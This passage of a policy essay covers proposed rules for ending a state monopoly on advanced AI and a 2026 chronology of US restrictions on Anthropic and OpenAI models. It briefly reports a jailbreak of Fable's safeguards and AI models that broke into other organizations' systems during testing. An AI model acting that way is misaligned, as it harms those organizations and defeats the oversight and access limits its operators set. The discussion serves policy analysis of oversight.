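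The holder therefore shouldn't decide when the emergency is over. A fixed end date would prevent endless delay, but it might come before the defenses are ready. A better rule would end the monopoly automatically unless outsiders voted to extend it. Suppose the monopoly needs an extension every two years, and three independent bodies must all agree to it, each with a 90% chance of agreeing. The monopoly then has about a 73% chance of getting one extension, but only about a 21% chance of getting five in a row. The votes would provide no check if the government controlled all three bodies.

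Some restrictions might still be necessary when the monopoly ends. The government could hand over the weights without publishing them, by transferring them to a coalition or to several guarded projects. Whoever receives them would need voting rules that the old rulers couldn't manipulate. Forethought warns that if every person has one vote, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, so it suggests fixing each country's share in advance.

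The outsiders also need a way to enforce the handover. Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, lost a referendum in 1988 that his own constitution required. He sought emergency powers, but the other members of the junta refused, and he left the presidency in 1990. The constitution's timetable held because the other commanders were willing to uphold it. For an AI project, courts or partner governments would need to control something the project depends on from the beginning, such as part of the key to the weights or the data centers that run them.

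AI might be able to enforce the agreement itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to uphold a compromise. The project's AI could, for example, be designed to stop obeying the government when its mandate expired. But the other parties would have to verify the AI's training, and current methods can't reliably do that. Because the agreement would be locked in, a mistake in the AI's instructions might also be impossible to correct.

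Other countries also need to believe that the handover will happen. If they fear that the project would rule them forever, they might attack it or steal the weights. Forethought's proposed promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would help only if those countries believed it, and China's government probably wouldn't believe a promise that the American president could cancel alone.

The length of the monopoly also matters. If a project has a 2% chance each year of becoming impossible to remove, the risk is about 4% over two years and 33% over twenty. The yearly risk would probably rise as AI replaced soldiers and officials, so the handover should happen while the government still depends on them. But biological defenses could take a decade or more to install, and AI might replace soldiers and officials much sooner.

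A gradual handover would reduce this conflict. The government could give up its monopoly on each capability as soon as the defenses against it were ready, perhaps starting with software security and leaving virus design until last. This would also show early whether the government would keep its promises. If officials refused to share even the safest capabilities on time, Congress could cut off the project's funding while the project still depended on it.

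## How the US government controlled access to AI models in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration repeatedly influenced who could use the strongest American AI models, though private companies still held the models. These interventions are the closest thing so far to a trial of government control over advanced AI. Some of the facts come from published documents and named sources, and others from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

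| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February and March | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labels the company a supply-chain risk | Public statements |
| June 2 | Trump orders officials to design a voluntary review of new models | Published order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic's statement and a letter that reporters saw |
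| June 26 | Some US organizations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | A letter that reporters saw and OpenAI's statement |
| June 30 | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models | News reports |
| July | The White House launches Gold Eagle | Public launch, but anonymous sources on its power over access, which the White House disputes |
| August 4 | AI companies agree to a review framework | Known meeting, but an unpublished framework |
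| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Public signing |
| December 3 | The six accept deadlines | White House statement |

### The quarrel with Anthropic and the June 2 order

The government's dispute with Anthropic began before the government restricted any model. The two sides had argued for months about how the military and intelligence agencies could use Anthropic's AI, and the Pentagon wanted the company to accept the same contract terms as its competitors. In February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. The Center for American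 Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. By early May the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's label, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Unnamed officials told the Times that the White House and intelligence agencies were also pushing for a classified contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency (NSA), partly to find software flaws.

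Mythos had meanwhile made the administration more willing to oversee AI. In May the Commerce Department arranged to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A draft executive order would have given the government access to new models up to 90 days before other partners, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The White House abruptly postponed the order after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

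Trump signed a revised version on June 2. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days of access before offering a covered model to "trusted partners", whom companies and officials would choose together. The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

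### The order of June 12

Ten days later, the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. At 1:15 p.m. on June 12, officials called the company and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, people briefed on the discussions told the Times. Anthropic asked what the problem was. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter imposing the controls, and it disabled both models for every customer.

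In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a special license to distribute the models "to all destinations worldwide" or to share them with anyone who was not a US citizen. He threatened criminal and civil penalties. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

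The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users, so it could comply safely only by cutting everyone off. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

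The Biden administration had restricted exports of some models' weights, which limited who could hold them. Lutnick's letter also restricted who could use models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called the result absurd because the Trump administration let companies export AI chips to China while denying the best American models to Canadians with green cards.

### The reasons officials gave

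Officials said little about why they acted. The administration worried that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could misuse powerful AI, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. A White House spokesperson said the order was part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards.

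Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers from the American and British governments, private organizations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. According to Anthropic, none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills.

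David Sacks, who had recently left as White House AI czar, gave a different account. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had reported the problem, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this.

Several people told the Times that the most influential warning came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon sells computing power to Anthropic and develops its own models. It declined to discuss what it had told the White House. Several officials thought a document from Amazon was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same worrying abilities.

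Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, but these officials partly agreed with the company. The Commerce Department's tests of Fable had reportedly found no significant problem. NSA officials reportedly took no part in the decision, even though Trump's order had made their director responsible for deciding which models had dangerous hacking abilities.

The worry was still reasonable. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and a model this good at hacking could then do more harm than earlier models. But the demonstration Anthropic described falls well short of a universal jailbreak, and seems a weak reason to give a company only 90 minutes' notice.

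It is hard to tell how much the earlier quarrel mattered. The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever". Two weeks later, however, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model it had not yet launched, so officials were probably worried about more than one company. The government had treated Anthropic differently, threatening it with prosecution after its model had launched.

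### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some US organizations. An unnamed source told Reuters that there were more than 100 of these organizations, including many Fortune 500 companies. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone that day. At the government's request, it instead offered the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

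The government lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

Some of the strongest objections came from people close to the administration or the industry. Sacks had called Anthropic's release of Fable reckless, but by late June he was warning that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, who might pay less for AI companies if officials could delay their best products. Other investors and executives wanted the government involved, but under clear rules.

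Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the government had "arbitrarily and abruptly" cut off foreign access to America's best models (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*). In his view, this showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own program for promoting AI exports. Applications for that program were due on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls.

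This pressure probably helped end the restrictions, though the evidence is circumstantial and Lutnick gave a different reason. The administration also had its own reasons to settle. It wanted to sell American AI abroad, and parts of it wanted Anthropic's models for the NSA.

The order may have done lasting damage abroad. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), a Brookings commentary by a former acting commerce secretary, compares it to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Those leaks led other countries to look for alternatives to American technology, and their distrust outlasted the reforms that followed. Kerry says the governments of 46 countries are now funding about 135 AI projects of their own, and the cutoff gave them another reason to do so.

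A country that depends on American models is only a user, but if it fears losing access, it has a reason to become a holder. Cutting off allies could therefore cause proliferation, which is a problem for the security case.

### Approved partners and an unpublished framework

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws like the one Trump's June order had requested. CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for the lists of partners given access to their restricted models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, one source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies took part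 voluntarily.

Both accounts could be partly right. No law required a company to drop a partner because an official objected, but after June 12 a company would have to wonder what might happen if it refused. The Center for American Progress therefore considers the system voluntary "in name only".

Sacks had the opposite worry, that the government was slowing American companies for nothing. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules", he wrote. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out on the day of CNBC's report and matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark.

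On August 4 leading AI companies met at the White House and agreed to the voluntary framework. CBS News reported on September 10 that the administration had still not published it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). It reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either term. Companies would submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies would review them.

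During the review, the company would reportedly keep the model in a high-security environment, record who used it and limit its own employees' access. Cotra also worries about the advantage that company insiders have over everyone else, and these measures would reduce it. But for up to 30 days, government reviewers might have freer access to a new model than most of the people who built it. The June order calls for limits on how the government uses such models, but the arrangement would still give officials a regular head start over courts, newspapers and opposition parties.

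Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework, even though nobody can recall them once they are released. The US government could hardly make a Chinese company wait for an American review. Some small American developers also complained, fearing that customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed.

Some secrecy is sensible, because published tests could show criminals which models are worth attacking, and the AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned that companies might game known benchmarks. Without revealing any test questions, though, officials could explain who makes the decisions, how a company can appeal and what a trusted partner has to do. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, membership in the trusted-partner program in September was perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies were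 confused about it.

The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this happened. If it had happened, voters might not have found out until after the election.

Critics on the left and the right agreed that the government had created a de facto licensing system. Thierer expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything Biden had done. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure and court review. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian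 agency instead of the national security agencies.

### The White House Accord

The administration's next agreement dealt mainly with how companies supervise their models, not with who can use them. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

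Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

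The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

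The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible priority because by August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another organization's systems during testing.

The deadlines do not require companies to give auditors the access needed to find a hidden loyalty, and they do not limit the government's power over the companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, so the administration has not adopted Trahan's idea of civilian oversight.

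### A judge or a shareholder

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because the people who evaluate models would not need a license. The proposal would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

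A court hearing in June would have forced officials to explain their reasons, and they would probably have lost if Anthropic described their evidence correctly. But the bill's standard might also protect a dangerous model. If a model raised the annual chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 3%, that would be a terrible risk, but a judge might not call it imminent.

A better rule might let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to justify the suspension to a judge within a week. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. Under this rule, the government would have had to convince a judge or restore access about 11 days sooner.

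Owning shares in AI companies would give officials a different kind of influence. On June 5, a week before the order against Anthropic, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, but Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but had no legal mechanism for this plan. In July, Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

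A 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion at the company's valuation of $850 billion. If a delayed launch cut that valuation by a tenth, the government would lose $4.25 billion, so officials would have a reason to approve a risky model. If the government owned part of only one company, it would also have a reason to delay that company's competitors. Equal stakes in every company would remove the incentive to delay competitors but strengthen the incentive to approve risky models.

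### Lessons for the two cases

The government got two of the world's strongest models switched off about four hours after its first phone call. This supports the security argument that governments can control models that stay on a company's servers, but it weakens the case for a monopoly, because the government did this without holding either model. Licensing or export controls might be enough if the companies guard their weights and obey the law, though neither could withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

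Acting fast did not help officials judge the danger well. Outsiders could question the decision because Anthropic published its own account and the cybersecurity expert Katie Moussouris, who had seen the research, said it did not describe a jailbreak. They could also compare Fable with OpenAI's models. If the government had built Fable in a classified project, the public might never have heard of the dispute.

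Advocates of broad access can point to how little power users had. Customers lost Fable without warning and had no say. But they could still use Anthropic's older models or switch to another company, which would have been impossible under a monopoly with one model. Competition protected them less from the government than from any single company, since the same administration held back GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

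The quick reversal is only mildly reassuring about superintelligence. Officials had reason to listen in June because they wanted companies to invest, allies to buy American technology and the NSA to have good tools. A government with its own superintelligence might not need the companies, the allies or the NSA. Fable and Mythos were also far from superintelligent. They could find software flaws but not replace the soldiers and officials a president depends on.

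The government also did not have a monopoly, because Anthropic kept the weights and continued to decide how to train its models. The government improvised the restrictions under rules it had not published, so the episode is poor evidence of how a carefully designed state project, with independent courts and a key divided among several parties, would behave.
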